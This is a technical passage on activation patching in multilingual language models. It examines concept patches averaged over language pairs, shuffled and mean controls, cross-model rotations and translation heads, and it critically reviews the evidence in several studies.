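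They plot all these conditions but mainly discuss the comparison with ordinary prompting. In Llama 2 7B, the patched definitions scored as well as or better than those from ordinary prompting, and Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same trends. This shows that a patch can do more than trigger a stored one-word translation. It is weaker evidence of how specific the inserted concept is, since "a yellow fruit" would score well for LEMON but might also come from a state for BANANA.

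The inserted states came from two kinds of source prompt, translations and definitions, and the results were similar. The state at the end of a word can reflect the task in the examples before it, but apparently that task makes little difference to how usable the state is. The comparison is cleanest when the concepts come from different languages, which they did not always do. For French definitions in Llama 2 7B, the source translations went from English into Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish. The patch came from the input word, so all four states belonged to the same English word. Their average therefore tested a change of output language in the source prompts more than a change of word.

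## Averaging the source over several language pairs

A patch from a single source prompt cannot show that languages share a representation, so Dumas and colleagues also averaged the states for one concept over several language pairs. They reasoned that a shared representation would survive averaging, whereas a blend of language-specific ones would disrupt the model's output.

### Independent or entangled

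The first of two competing hypotheses is that the state at the word being translated represents concept and language independently. The state for German "Buch" (book) would have one part for BOOK and another for German, and either could change without the other. The model would translate by finding the concept and expressing it in the output language, which would take one mechanism per output language.

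Under the other hypothesis, the concept is always entangled with its language, so the state represents a specifically German BOOK. The model must then also determine the input language and apply a mechanism for that pair, such as German to Chinese. With ten languages, the model would need 90 of these mechanisms, compared with 10 under the independent hypothesis.

Patching from a single source prompt can't show whether the model represents concept and language independently or entangles them, because both hypotheses predict the same output. Suppose the state for "Buch" from a German-Italian prompt is patched into a French-Chinese prompt. If concept and language are independent, the model reads BOOK and writes it in Chinese. If they are entangled, it reads a German BOOK and translates it from German to Chinese. The earlier finding that Llama 2 7B determines the output language before the concept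 doesn't distinguish the hypotheses either, since both allow that order.

### What averaging should do to each

If concept and language are independent, the state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is a sum of two parts, $z_C + z_{\ell_i}$. The average over $k$ source prompts is then:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The concept part is the same in every term, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The language parts blend, which should do little harm because the model takes the output language from the target prompt.

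In an invented example with two-dimensional states, the independent version encodes the concept in the first number (2 for BOOK, −2 for LEMON) and the language in the second. In the entangled version, the direction that separates the two concepts is different for each language.

| Source language | BOOK, independent | LEMON, independent | BOOK, entangled | LEMON, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
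| German | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Spanish | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1.7) | (1, −1.7) |
| Russian | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1.7) | (1, 1.7) |
| Average | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first number of the average still identifies the concept in the independent version, but BOOK and LEMON have the same average in the entangled version, so the model could not distinguish them.

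The entangled states cancel out completely only because they have so few dimensions. A state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, enough to give each language its own axis. With three axes, the states for BOOK could be (2, 0, 0) in German, (0, 2, 0) in Spanish and (0, 0, 2) in Russian, with the signs reversed for LEMON. The average for BOOK is then about (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). A German-Chinese mechanism that reads only the first number gets a weaker signal that still points to BOOK. The signals for the Spanish-Chinese and Russian-Chinese mechanisms also point to BOOK, so all three mechanisms would favour the same Chinese word.

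Entangled representations could therefore survive averaging, and the agreement between mechanisms might improve the answer. Dumas and colleagues expected the languages to interfere with each other, which is plausible if the model first has to identify a single input language. But the hypothesis doesn't specify how strong the interference would be. A successful averaged patch is therefore weaker evidence against it than the two-dimensional example suggests.

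Varying the number of languages would make the test stricter. If every language has its own axis, an average over $k$ languages, scaled back to the original length, keeps $1/\sqrt{k}$ of each language's signal, or 45 per cent for five languages and 32 per cent for ten. A concept component shared across the languages would not weaken this way.

### The experiment and its control

In the French-Chinese experiment on 200 concept pairs, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five source prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If the two lists are in matching order, the pairs run from German-Italian to Russian-Korean.

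In Llama 2 7B, patches from a single German-Italian prompt gave the source concept a very high probability in Chinese, and averaged patches raised it further. The researchers compare this to a majority vote, in which languages with a good representation of a concept outweigh those without one. They found the same improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, and concluded that all these models use language-independent concepts.

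Averaging any five states might have helped, for example by removing noise from the solved examples, so the researchers also averaged over five German-Italian prompts that ended with the same word but had different examples. One prompt might include "Dorf" (village) and another "Zitrone" (lemon) before ending with "Buch" (book). This average did no better than a single patch. Their explanation is that new examples add no information about the concept BOOK, whereas another language may have a better state for it.

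This result fits a simple model of the errors. Suppose each state differs from the ideal one because the model represents that word imperfectly in that language, and because the examples disturb it slightly. Let the variance of the word error be 4 and that of the example error 1, with all errors independent. The total error variance is then:

| Patch | Word error | Example error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
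| One prompt | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average of five contexts, one language pair | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Average of five language pairs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Averaging over contexts does not reduce the word error because every prompt contains the same German word, but averaging over languages does, as long as the error is not the same in every language. The control therefore suggests that most of the error in a single patch comes from the word and its language.

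The gain from averaging is evidence that the model can use a combination of states from different languages, but it doesn't show that these states are the same apart from noise. The parts that encode the concept could differ systematically between German and Russian and still overlap enough for an average to work.

### Which languages produce the gain

One of the five states in the average over language pairs came from the Chinese word for the source concept, which was also the correct answer. Neither the German-Italian patch nor the average over contexts used that word. The average over language pairs may have done better than both because of this one state, without any benefit from combining languages.

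More generally, the average might beat the German patch only because some other source is better than German. Suppose patches from the five language pairs, used separately, induced the right word for 60 (German), 65, 90, 70 and 65 per cent of concepts, and the average patch did so for 80 per cent. Averaging would seem to add 20 points over the German patch, but the best single patch would beat the average by 10 points.

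Patching from each language pair separately would show whether the average beats the best single pair. Leaving out one pair at a time would show whether the result depends on a particular language, and the average without Chinese would be especially informative.

Körner and colleagues largely kept the right answer out of the sources by excluding the target languages, and their averaged patches still did better relative to the unpatched baseline than same-pair patches did. This suggests that an average can beat a single source without help from the target languages. But part of the difference could come from better sources. For a target pair such as Estonian-English, the same-pair patch comes from one of the model's weaker languages, while the average includes stronger ones such as Spanish. The copy-task patch is also a single-pair comparison, but it comes from the model's strongest language.

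Averaging can also improve the score by reducing ambiguity. A word may have a second meaning in one language that its translations lack, and Körner and colleagues point out that averaging over many pairs favours the shared meaning. The average may then induce the expected word more often, even if none of the sources represents the intended meaning especially well.

### Shared spellings and scripts

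An average could preserve information about spelling as well as meaning, because some of the source languages have similar words. German "Buch" and Dutch "boek" are related, and Spanish "cultura" closely resembles English "culture". This matters most for English output, since a spelling shared by several European languages may be close to the correct English word. Four of the seven input languages in the French-English average (Spanish, Polish, Estonian and Finnish) use the Latin alphabet.

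In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used averaged patches to compare scripts. They studied languages such as Hindi and Malayalam in their native scripts and in romanized form, which spells the same words in Latin letters (the Hindi word for flower becomes "phool"). They averaged the patches because a patch from a single prompt might reflect peculiarities of one language or script.

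They first patched from a Hindi-Italian prompt to a Malayalam-Italian one in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, then repeated the experiment with the Hindi words in Latin letters. Next, they averaged over several Indian languages, once with all the source words in native script and once with all of them romanized. Each plot covered 200 samples and showed the mean probability of the source concept in Italian for patches starting at different layers.

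The native and romanized curves were nearly identical. Saji and colleagues measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and got values below 0.01 for both the single and the averaged patches. They conclude that the model encodes concepts similarly in either script.

The result makes it unlikely that concept patching depends on one particular spelling. But similar curves show only that native and romanized states work about equally well. The curves would also match if the model had separate representations for native and romanized Hindi, and each induced the right word for 80 per cent of concepts. Averaging the native and romanized states of the same word would better test whether they share a representation, for the same reason that Dumas and colleagues averaged over languages.

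KL divergence also compares distributions that sum to 1, but the probabilities in a curve over layers do not. If the researchers rescaled the curves to sum to 1, they removed any difference in overall height, so the plots are better evidence that the success rates were similar.

The output language was Italian in every source and target prompt. The solved examples come before the source word, so the model's state at that word could already contain some information about the Italian answer. The experiment therefore varies the input language but does not test whether the concept works in a new output language.

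### States that no prompt produces

A patch from a single prompt inserts a state that the model has computed, but an average may not match any state that a prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions push states outside their natural range. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the model. But it can also produce the expected answer by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

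They did not test averages of whole states, but one of their examples shows what could go wrong. In it, a small circuit has three units, and a positive total means class A. The two natural class-A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. The intervention takes a class-B state and adds the difference between the average class-A state and the average class-B state. In one case, the total becomes positive only because the third unit activates, which it never does in natural class-A states.

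Replacing the class-B state with the plain average of the two class-A states makes the circuit fail, unlike the other intervention, which produces a misleading success. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units with the weights that Grant and colleagues give. The total is zero, so the circuit no longer detects class A.

Each unit activates if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The sum for an average state is the average of the sums for the separate states, so if none of the separate states activates the unit, their average doesn't either. As a related safeguard, Grant and colleagues propose moving altered states into the convex hull of a class, which is the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. An averaged patch for BOOK is already in the convex hull of the states for BOOK. It may still be unlike any natural state, just as the centre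 of a ring is an average of points on the ring but isn't on the ring itself. Later layers could therefore still respond to it in unusual ways.

Concept patching also limits how the model can use the averaged state. Only later tokens can use it, through attention, which passes on a weighted sum of the numbers in a state. These tokens therefore receive roughly an average of what the separate source states would have given them, though averaging may change how strongly they attend to the word.

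An average is also usually shorter than the vectors that went into it, because the parts on which they disagree cancel out. For $k$ vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of $c$ between every two, the relative length of the average is:

$$\frac{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}}$$

The average of five vectors of equal length is 0.92 times as long as each of them if their pairwise cosine similarity is 0.8, and 0.77 times as long if it is 0.5. In Llama 2, the shorter length should have almost no effect on the patch, because the model rescales each state before attention. The rescaling also enlarges whatever the source states have in common, so the concept may have a stronger effect than in a single patch. OLMo-2 rescales the output of attention instead of its input, so a short state could have less influence. This might contribute to the weaker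 performance of averaged patches in OLMo-2, which a researcher could check by scaling each average up to a typical length.

### Patches along a single direction

A related criticism concerns patches that replace only part of a state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along one direction $v$, a vector of length 1 that may represent a feature. The patch gives the target state the source state's value along $v$ and leaves everything else unchanged:

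$$h_T^{\text{patched}} = h_T + \big(v \cdot h_S - v \cdot h_T\big)\,v$$

Patching along a direction $v$ can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use $v$ for that feature. This happens when $v$ combines a disconnected direction, along which the activations differ between the prompts but don't affect the output, with a dormant direction, along which the activations are the same in both prompts but can affect the output if changed.

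For example, suppose each state is a pair of numbers, its value along the disconnected direction followed by its value along the dormant one. The source state is (1, 0) and the target state is (−1, 0). Patching along the diagonal between the two directions changes the target state to (0, 1). The dormant value was 0 in both prompts and is now 1, which can change the answer.

A whole-state patch would instead insert (1, 0), leaving the dormant value at 0, so the illusion could not arise in this way. An average of several source states would also keep the dormant value at 0 if it is 0 in each of them. Makelov and colleagues also argue that patches along directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than patches inside feed-forward layers. The criticism is therefore a weak objection to concept patches, which replace the whole residual stream at one position.

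The illusion is mainly a danger when researchers train a direction to produce the desired answer, because the trained direction may rely on a shortcut. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts. When the added pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the trained directions' successes on a task of choosing between "he" and "she" relied mainly on those pathways. Concept patching has no such training step, since the researcher only copies or averages states. It is less certain how often the illusion occurs in unmodified models, and Liu and Chen note that Wu and colleagues disputed that it is common in practice.

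Liu and Chen also checked ordinary whole-state patches in the unmodified models. They reran each successful patch while keeping units in later layers within the range seen in natural runs with the same output. They then measured how much the model's preference for the answer weakened. None of the successful patches depended mainly on activity outside that range. The check detected 80 to 94 per cent of misleading successes when the added pathways pushed individual units out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

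These patches came from single runs on simple English tasks, so the result doesn't cover averages or translation. The same check should be possible for concept patching, because the unpatched baseline provides natural runs with the right output. A researcher could record the model's activity as it translates BOOK into Chinese with many sets of examples, then keep the patched run's activity within the recorded range and see whether the model still produces the Chinese word.

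## Patches taken from the wrong content

The patches described so far all carry the right concept, whether they come from English, the target prompt's own languages or an average. A mismatched patch carries the wrong concept, taken from a prompt that the model handles well, to test whether the patch's content matters.

This control matters more when both prompts have the same content and the researcher is looking for a better answer, as in the experiment by Qian and Scherrer. The improvement there could come from the content or from a clearer signal about which language to write. The control matters less in the mill and skirt example, because the answer "moulin" is already specific evidence.

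### One sentence, two translation directions

Their main model is Gemma 3 4B. Each prompt has five solved examples followed by a sentence to translate. The source prompt uses a direction in which the model translates that sentence well, and the target prompt one in which it does badly. For instance, the model might translate the Hindi version of a sentence into good English but the Kashmiri version into poor Chinese. There are 22 such pairings:

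- In seven, both prompts ask for the same output language. The patch cannot change the language, so a better score has to come from something else, such as the content.
- In nine, both prompts contain the same sentence in the same input language but ask for different output languages. These test the choice of language.
- In six, the prompts differ in both input and output language, as in the Hindi and Kashmiri example. A better score could come from the language or the content.

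The patch replaces the state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. That token is always the colon after the name of the output language, so it has the same function in both prompts. The patch applies only while the model predicts the first token of its translation. The model generates later tokens without patching, although they can still attend to the altered position.

### Four patches with different amounts of content

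For sentence $i$, let $s_i$ be the state at the end of the source prompt and $t_i$ the state at the end of the target prompt, both at the chosen layer. A bar marks the average over all $N$ sentences in the pairing.

| Patch | State after the patch |
|---|---|
| Matched | $s_i$ |
| Shuffled | $s_{\pi(i)}$, where $\pi(i) \neq i$ |
| Mean | $\gamma\,\bar{s}$ |
| Mean difference | $t_i + (\bar{s} - \bar{t})$ |

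The matched patch is the ordinary one. The shuffled patch uses a random reordering $\pi$ to give each sentence the state of a different sentence. All source prompts in a direction have the same five solved examples, so the source prompts for the matched and shuffled patches differ only in the final sentence.

The mean patch blends all the sentences, which leaves little of any one of them. Because averaging also shortens a state, the factor $\gamma$ restores the typical length, so that a failure cannot be due to the shortening:

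$$\gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert s_j\rVert}{\lVert \bar{s}\rVert}$$

The mean-difference patch keeps the target prompt's own state and adds the same vector for every sentence. If this produces an effect, the effect depends on a single direction in the state, not on the particular sentence.

Since every sentence goes through all four conditions, the researchers can compare the patches sentence by sentence. With $g_i$ as the gain in score for sentence $i$, the average difference between two patches is:

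$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i^{\text{matched}} - g_i^{\text{shuffled}}\big)$$

They test it with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the $n$ differences with replacement 10,000 times and recomputes the mean each time. The spread of these means indicates how far $\bar{d}$ could differ from zero just because of which sentences were sampled.

### A switch to English without the content

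In six of the pairings, only the source prompt asks for English. Qian and Scherrer scored the patched outputs against the English reference translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in words and short character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Up to layer 14, every patch gained less than 2 points. The gains then rose abruptly:

| Patch | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
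| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

At layer 16, the matched and shuffled patches differed by only 0.02 points (p = 0.96). A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well because the patch mainly switched the output to English. The model could still read the right sentence from the rest of the prompt. Without the shuffled patch for comparison, the 28.5-point gain could have looked like a transfer of the sentence's meaning.

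A score based on character overlap makes the gain look larger, because even a poor English translation shares more characters with an English reference than a Chinese text does. On xCOMET-XL, a learned quality score that normally runs from 0 to 1, the matched patch's gain was only from 0.06 to 0.18.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the signal at layer 16 as a default towards English. The mean-difference patch complicates this, because subtracting one average from the other would cancel a signal that was equally strong in all prompts. The signal must therefore be stronger in prompts that ask for English.

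Two other results fit the idea of a default better. When the source prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch happened less often and mostly later, at layers 22 to 24. A patch changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in at most 44 per cent of cases, and from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in at most 12 per cent. The logit lens also showed English function words during translation from English to Nynorsk, with a total probability of 1.2 per cent at layer 16, 47 per cent at layer 22 and 3 per cent near the top. But the input was also English, so some of this could be a tendency to copy.

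### Content one layer later

The seven pairings with the same output language show when the content of the sentence begins to matter. At layer 17, the matched patch improved chrF++ by 1.79 points, while the shuffled patch lowered it by 2.35 and the mean patch by 0.34. The reported paired gap between matched and shuffled was 4.43 points, compared with 0.43 one layer earlier. (Subtracting the two averages at layer 17 gives 4.14, so the figures may weight the sentences differently.)

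The smaller gap at layer 16 has a p-value of 0.04, but with 18 layers tested, about one would reach that level by chance. The gap at layer 17 is much clearer (p < 0.001) and persists through the higher layers.

More than half of the gap between the matched and mismatched patches comes from the damage done by the wrong sentence. The gap is good evidence that the state contains information about a particular sentence by layer 17, but the right state repaired the translation only slightly. The mean patch is a better baseline for measuring that repair because it contains no competing sentence. The matched patch scored about 2 points higher than the mean patch.

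The reading questions gave a larger effect. With the matched patch, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean patches, accuracy levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The matched patch also made the model choose the same option as in the source run 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the shuffled patch. But the inserted state may contain little more than the chosen letter, which would raise accuracy as much as an understanding of the passage would.

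Qian and Scherrer then removed the sentence-specific part of the source state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state down into a small number of active features (between 100 and 150 at a time for Gemma). They classed a feature as shared if it was active for at least 90 per cent of the sentences in a pairing, and subtracted the other features. Compared with the full matched patch, this raised the score by 4.60 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 at layer 28. Subtracting an equal amount of randomly chosen features did more damage at the layers compared, so removing part of the state does not fully explain the losses.

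At higher layers, which patch looks best again depends on the metric. In the six pairings where only the source prompt asks for English, the mean patch beat the matched patch on chrF++ from layer 20 onward. At layer 32 it led by 4.8 points, but the two were level on xCOMET-XL. The researchers conclude that the matched patch changes the wording without making the translation less accurate.

### Replications and limits

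The same order appeared in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Layer where content appears | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the switch (chrF++) | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled when content appears (chrF++) | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |
| Reading accuracy at the final layer, matched | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
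| Reading accuracy at the final layer, shuffled | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

At the switch, the gap is larger in Qwen than in Llama, but it is statistically significant only in Llama. A non-significant difference therefore doesn't prove that the content had no effect. The gap's share of the whole effect is more informative, and in Llama it was 1.6 per cent of a 46.6-point gain. Llama also moved towards English gradually, over layers 10 to 13, so the two stages are harder to separate.

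In the pooled Gemma results, 500 of the 980 sentences behind the switch to English come from one pairing, Hindi-English with Kashmiri-Chinese. But the switch came at layers 15 to 17 in all six pairings, so its timing does not depend on that one. When the target prompt asked for Kashmiri, which Gemma writes very badly, all four patches changed the language together at layer 17, with no separation between language and content. Almost any inserted state seems to override such a weak output language.

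These experiments also tested only the end of the prompt. The control also applies to concept patches, but the layer numbers do not, because concept patches go in at the word being translated, where the content is available in much earlier layers. For a patch that carries MILL, the shuffled version would be the state for another source concept, such as BOOK, and the mean version would average the states for all the source concepts. A researcher could get a shuffled control without new runs by checking how often patches for other concepts produced "moulin". The rate should be close to the floor.

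### Randomised source prompts

A mismatched patch can also show that a state contains little that the answer depends on. When Dumas and colleagues replaced the state at the end of a French-Chinese prompt with the one from a German-Italian prompt, the answer did not change at layers 0 to 11. But both were translation prompts, so the inserted state might have contained a general instruction to translate, which would have left the answer unchanged because the target prompt required the same instruction.

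They therefore made source prompts with no possible answer. One line might pair the German word for cat with the Italian word for dog, and the next the Japanese word for owl with the Hindi word for sun. The letters A and B replaced the names of the languages. Other versions also changed the layout:

| Source prompt | Probability of the right answer in the target prompt |
|---|---|
| Random words and languages, usual layout | No drop at layers 0–11 |
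| No examples, only the label and opening quotation mark | Drops from layer 4 |
| Random words, with "@" in place of quotation marks | Drops in early layers, little affected at layers 5–11 |
| The "@" version with its characters shuffled | Very low, but not zero |

Patching in a state from a meaningless task did no harm as long as the layout was familiar. Dumas and colleagues conclude that up to layer 11, the last token's state only marks where the translated word should go. The version with "@" suggests that by about layer 5 this marker no longer depends on which symbol is used.

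They also conclude that the state contains no translation-specific information at these layers, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. Higher layers can still read the solved examples, so they could restore information that the patch removed. The experiment shows only that the model does not need translation-specific information in that state, and some could still be there.

### Patches between separately trained models

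Taking the source state from a different model is a stricter test of whether languages share a representation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* does this with small Goldfish models, each trained on one language. In a check of the main training texts, at most 0.1 per cent of the lines in the non-English texts were in English.

The researchers run the English model on a capital-naming prompt such as "The capital of France is" and insert its state for "France" into the German model's run on the same sentence about another country. They check whether "Paris" becomes more likely. The 30 countries give 870 ordered pairs.

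Two models trained separately have no reason to use the same coordinates, even if they organise concepts in the same way. The researchers therefore fit a rotation (which may include a reflection) from one model's states to the other's:

$$W^{*} = \underset{W^{\top}W = I}{\arg\min}\; \lVert XW - Y\rVert^{2}$$

Each row of $X$ is the English model's state for a sentence, and the same row of $Y$ is the German model's state for that sentence's translation. The condition $W^{\top}W = I$ means the map preserves all lengths and angles. The researchers fitted the map on about 4,000 pairs of parallel sentences, not on the capitals, so a patch can succeed only if the map also works on a new task.

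They compared the rotated state with several others:

- The German model's own state for the new country shows how well the patch works without a change of model. It raised the right capital's probability in 76 to 98 per cent of cases across five target languages. The rotated English state did so in 66 to 85 per cent.
- The English state without the rotation scored below 50 per cent. The German model apparently read it as a signal for something else.
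- Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the English model's states scored close to 50 per cent.

The researchers chose the starting layer for each language based on the results, which probably inflates the rotation's scores. For German, the rotation reached 85 per cent with the chosen layer and 79.7 per cent when they fixed the start at layer 2.

The failure of the unrotated states shows that separately trained models can have similar internal geometry and still be unable to use each other's states. Within a single multilingual model such as EuroLLM, patches between languages work without a rotation, so the languages must share some coordinates as well as a similar structure.

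The random patch is labelled "shuffled", but it does not come from another country as Qian and Scherrer's comes from another sentence. It therefore differs from the matching patch in more than content, because it may not represent a country at all. The results for other kinds of fact show how much this can matter. All of these patches go from English to German and start at layer 2:

| Fact | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random state |
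|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Composer of a work | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Inventor of an invention | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

Random noise scored from 5.3 to 64.3 per cent, so 50 per cent is not a reliable chance level. For continents, noise probably makes every continent less likely, including the right one. The rotated state's 53.3 per cent is therefore far above the noise score, even though it is close to 50 per cent. The high score for composers rests on only 56 combinations, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the random patch. The rotated state scored higher than the German model's own state for composers and inventors, so the German model's own state is not a strict upper limit.

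### A rise that was not specific to the answer

The researchers also tried an affine map, which drops the condition on $W$ and adds a constant vector. It reproduced the target model's states more closely than the rotation did, with an average squared error of 0.439 instead of 0.689. But it did worse at matching a sentence with its translation and in the patching experiment.

The researchers compared how a patch changed the probabilities of two answers. If the patch carries France and the German prompt is about Italy, the probability of Paris should rise more than that of Rome. With the affine map, both rose, and Rome often rose more. The map had enlarged the inserted state, which made capitals more likely in general. The researchers call this a uniform bias shift and exclude the affine map from their main results.

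The headline measure would have counted many of these cases as successes, since it only requires Paris to rise. Even the stricter comparison has a gap, as these invented changes in log-probability show:

| What the patch does | Paris | Rome | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all capitals more likely | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Erases Italy without adding France | +0.3 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Replaces Italy with France | +1.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

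All three patches pass the main test. Comparing Paris with Rome rules out only the first. Paris also has to rise more than capitals that belong to neither prompt to rule out the second. A true shuffled patch would provide much the same comparison by inserting the state for Spain and measuring the change for Paris.

This comparison is less important in studies that score whole words, because a patch that made every French noun slightly more likely would rarely change the output from "jupe" to "moulin".

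### Corrupting one part of the task

Researchers can also damage one part of the target prompt, rather than change the content of the patch, and look for the components that repair the damage. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) did this with two kinds of solved examples. One kind had translations with the right meaning in a mixture of wrong languages, and the other had random, unrelated sentences in the right language. The paper then restored one attention head at a time to its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct next token became.

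In Gemma 3 12B, the top heads for the two kinds of damage were largely different. The top 5 per cent for each had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either), so about 23 per cent of each set also belonged to the other.

The heads that repaired the meaning do not seem to carry the meaning of any particular sentence. Lasnier and colleagues averaged the outputs of these heads over many prompts, did the same for the language heads, and added both averages to a prompt with no instructions or examples. The model then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. The averages also worked when they came from other translation directions. A signal can therefore improve the meaning of a translation without containing that meaning, and a shuffled or mean patch is meant to detect this possibility. In Qian and Scherrer's experiment, the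 mean patch did not help when the output language stayed the same, perhaps because the five solved examples had already made the task clear.

Lasnier and colleagues also switched off the language heads, with randomly chosen heads as a control. With 1 per cent of the language heads removed, Gemma could no longer keep to the right language when translating out of English. When translating into English, it still wrote English whether they removed language heads or random ones. This is further evidence of a default towards English, and it comes from removing components instead of inserting states.

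### Random captions

In some tasks, matching content makes a very large difference. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied models that match images with captions and do much worse with captions in languages such as Swahili and Telugu than with English ones. Three layers before the end of the text network, they replaced the state at the end of each non-English caption with the state from the English caption for the same image. As a control, they used the state from a random English caption.

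| Model | No patch | Matching English caption | Random English caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-2 | 44.1% | 73.4% | 7.7% |
| SigLIP-2 | 21.7% | 66.6% | 5.2% |

The figures are the share of correct matches among 1,000 images, averaged over five languages. The random captions also provided a general English signal but made the results much worse, so that signal cannot explain the improvement. The improvement also does not depend on using English. In MetaCLIP-2, the matching English state raised accuracy for Swahili from 22.1 to 69.1 per cent, and a matching French state raised it to 78.7 per cent.

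The model uses the state at the end of the caption as its summary of the text, so a random caption supplies a summary of the wrong image. This makes the low accuracy less surprising. Accuracy is well above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, presumably because the last three layers still have access to the original words. Han and colleagues also inserted random noise of the same length as a real state, and accuracy fell to 1.6 per cent in MetaCLIP-2 and 3.2 per cent in SigLIP-2. Noise alone could not serve as the control for English, because it removes both the language and the content.

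## Gains over the baseline that come from changed behaviour

Qian and Scherrer were concerned that a gain might come from a signal with no content, which a mismatched patch can rule out. But a patch with the right content can also beat the unpatched baseline without the model translating any better. Körner and colleagues found this by reading EuroLLM's answers as well as scoring them. Some gains came from the model choosing a different meaning, or translating a word it would otherwise have copied. Dumas and colleagues had attributed the gain from averaging to a clearer signal about the concept.

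### Apparent errors in unpatched translation

Körner and colleagues used French-English as a case study and found that many apparent errors were weak evidence of how well the model knew French. Besides "coin", the model copied the homograph "course" when the expected answer was "racing". These are real mistakes, but the model may know what a French word means and still copy it. The loanword "balustrade" and the translation "woman" for "femme" were valid answers that the dictionary did not list.

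Such mismatches arise partly because the experiment uses the word list in reverse. According to *Multi-SimLex* (2020), which introduced the list, the translators started from pairs of English words and had to choose two different translations that preserved the relation between them. Estonian has one direct translation, "puit", for both "wood" and "timber", so they translated "timber" as a compound that literally means "wood material". Körner and colleagues dropped the original pairings, which had given the translators context. "Femme" is a good French translation of "wife", but someone who sees only "femme" has no reason to prefer "wife" to "woman".

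Human translators often disagreed even when they had that context. For each language, a second translator worked through a sample of 100 pairs. The two translators chose the same word for 78.2 per cent of French nouns, 84.5 per cent of Mandarin nouns and 95.5 per cent of Russian nouns. A competent translator into Mandarin could therefore lose about 15 percentage points under exact matching. Translation into English has no comparable figure, because the English words are the originals.

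### How patching changes the answer

French "avocat" means both avocado and attorney. EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" without a patch and as the expected "attorney" with an averaged patch. For Spanish "mañana", the patch changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow". Körner and colleagues do not name the expected word, but it was presumably "tomorrow", since the patch comes from other languages' words for the expected concept. For French "tour", the model copied the word when unpatched and gave the expected "tower" when patched.

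The researchers attribute the changes of sense to averaging, which favours the meaning the languages share. For example, Spanish "abogado" and Finnish "asianajaja" both mean attorney, and neither can mean avocado.

However, averaging may not be necessary for this. The source prompts for a French-English target exclude French, so "avocat" appears in neither the source prompts nor the target prompt. Even a patch from a single Finnish-Polish prompt should therefore favour "attorney". Averaging should help when one of the source words is ambiguous, but less so when several share the same ambiguity. Polish "zamek" and Russian "замок" can each mean castle or lock, so only words from the other languages in the average could distinguish the two meanings.

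Patches from single language pairs could test this. If a Finnish-Polish patch produced "attorney" as often as the average did, replacing the French word would be enough to explain the change. A same-pair patch takes its state from "avocat" itself, so it should often still produce "avocado". This may partly explain why same-pair patches did no better than the baseline, while averaged patches often did. It may also help explain why Dumas and colleagues saw no gain from averaging over different solved examples for the same German word, since any ambiguity in that word would have remained.

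The patched run contains no "tour" to copy, which explains the change from "tour" to "tower" more simply than Körner and colleagues' claim that patching discourages the model from copying homographs. The last line of the target prompt contains the French word for another concept, and the source prompts contain words such as Spanish "torre" and Finnish "torni". The heads that Feucht and colleagues found to copy single tokens could reproduce parts of those words, but not the French spelling. The patch therefore removes the opportunity to copy "tour" rather than making the model better at avoiding that error.

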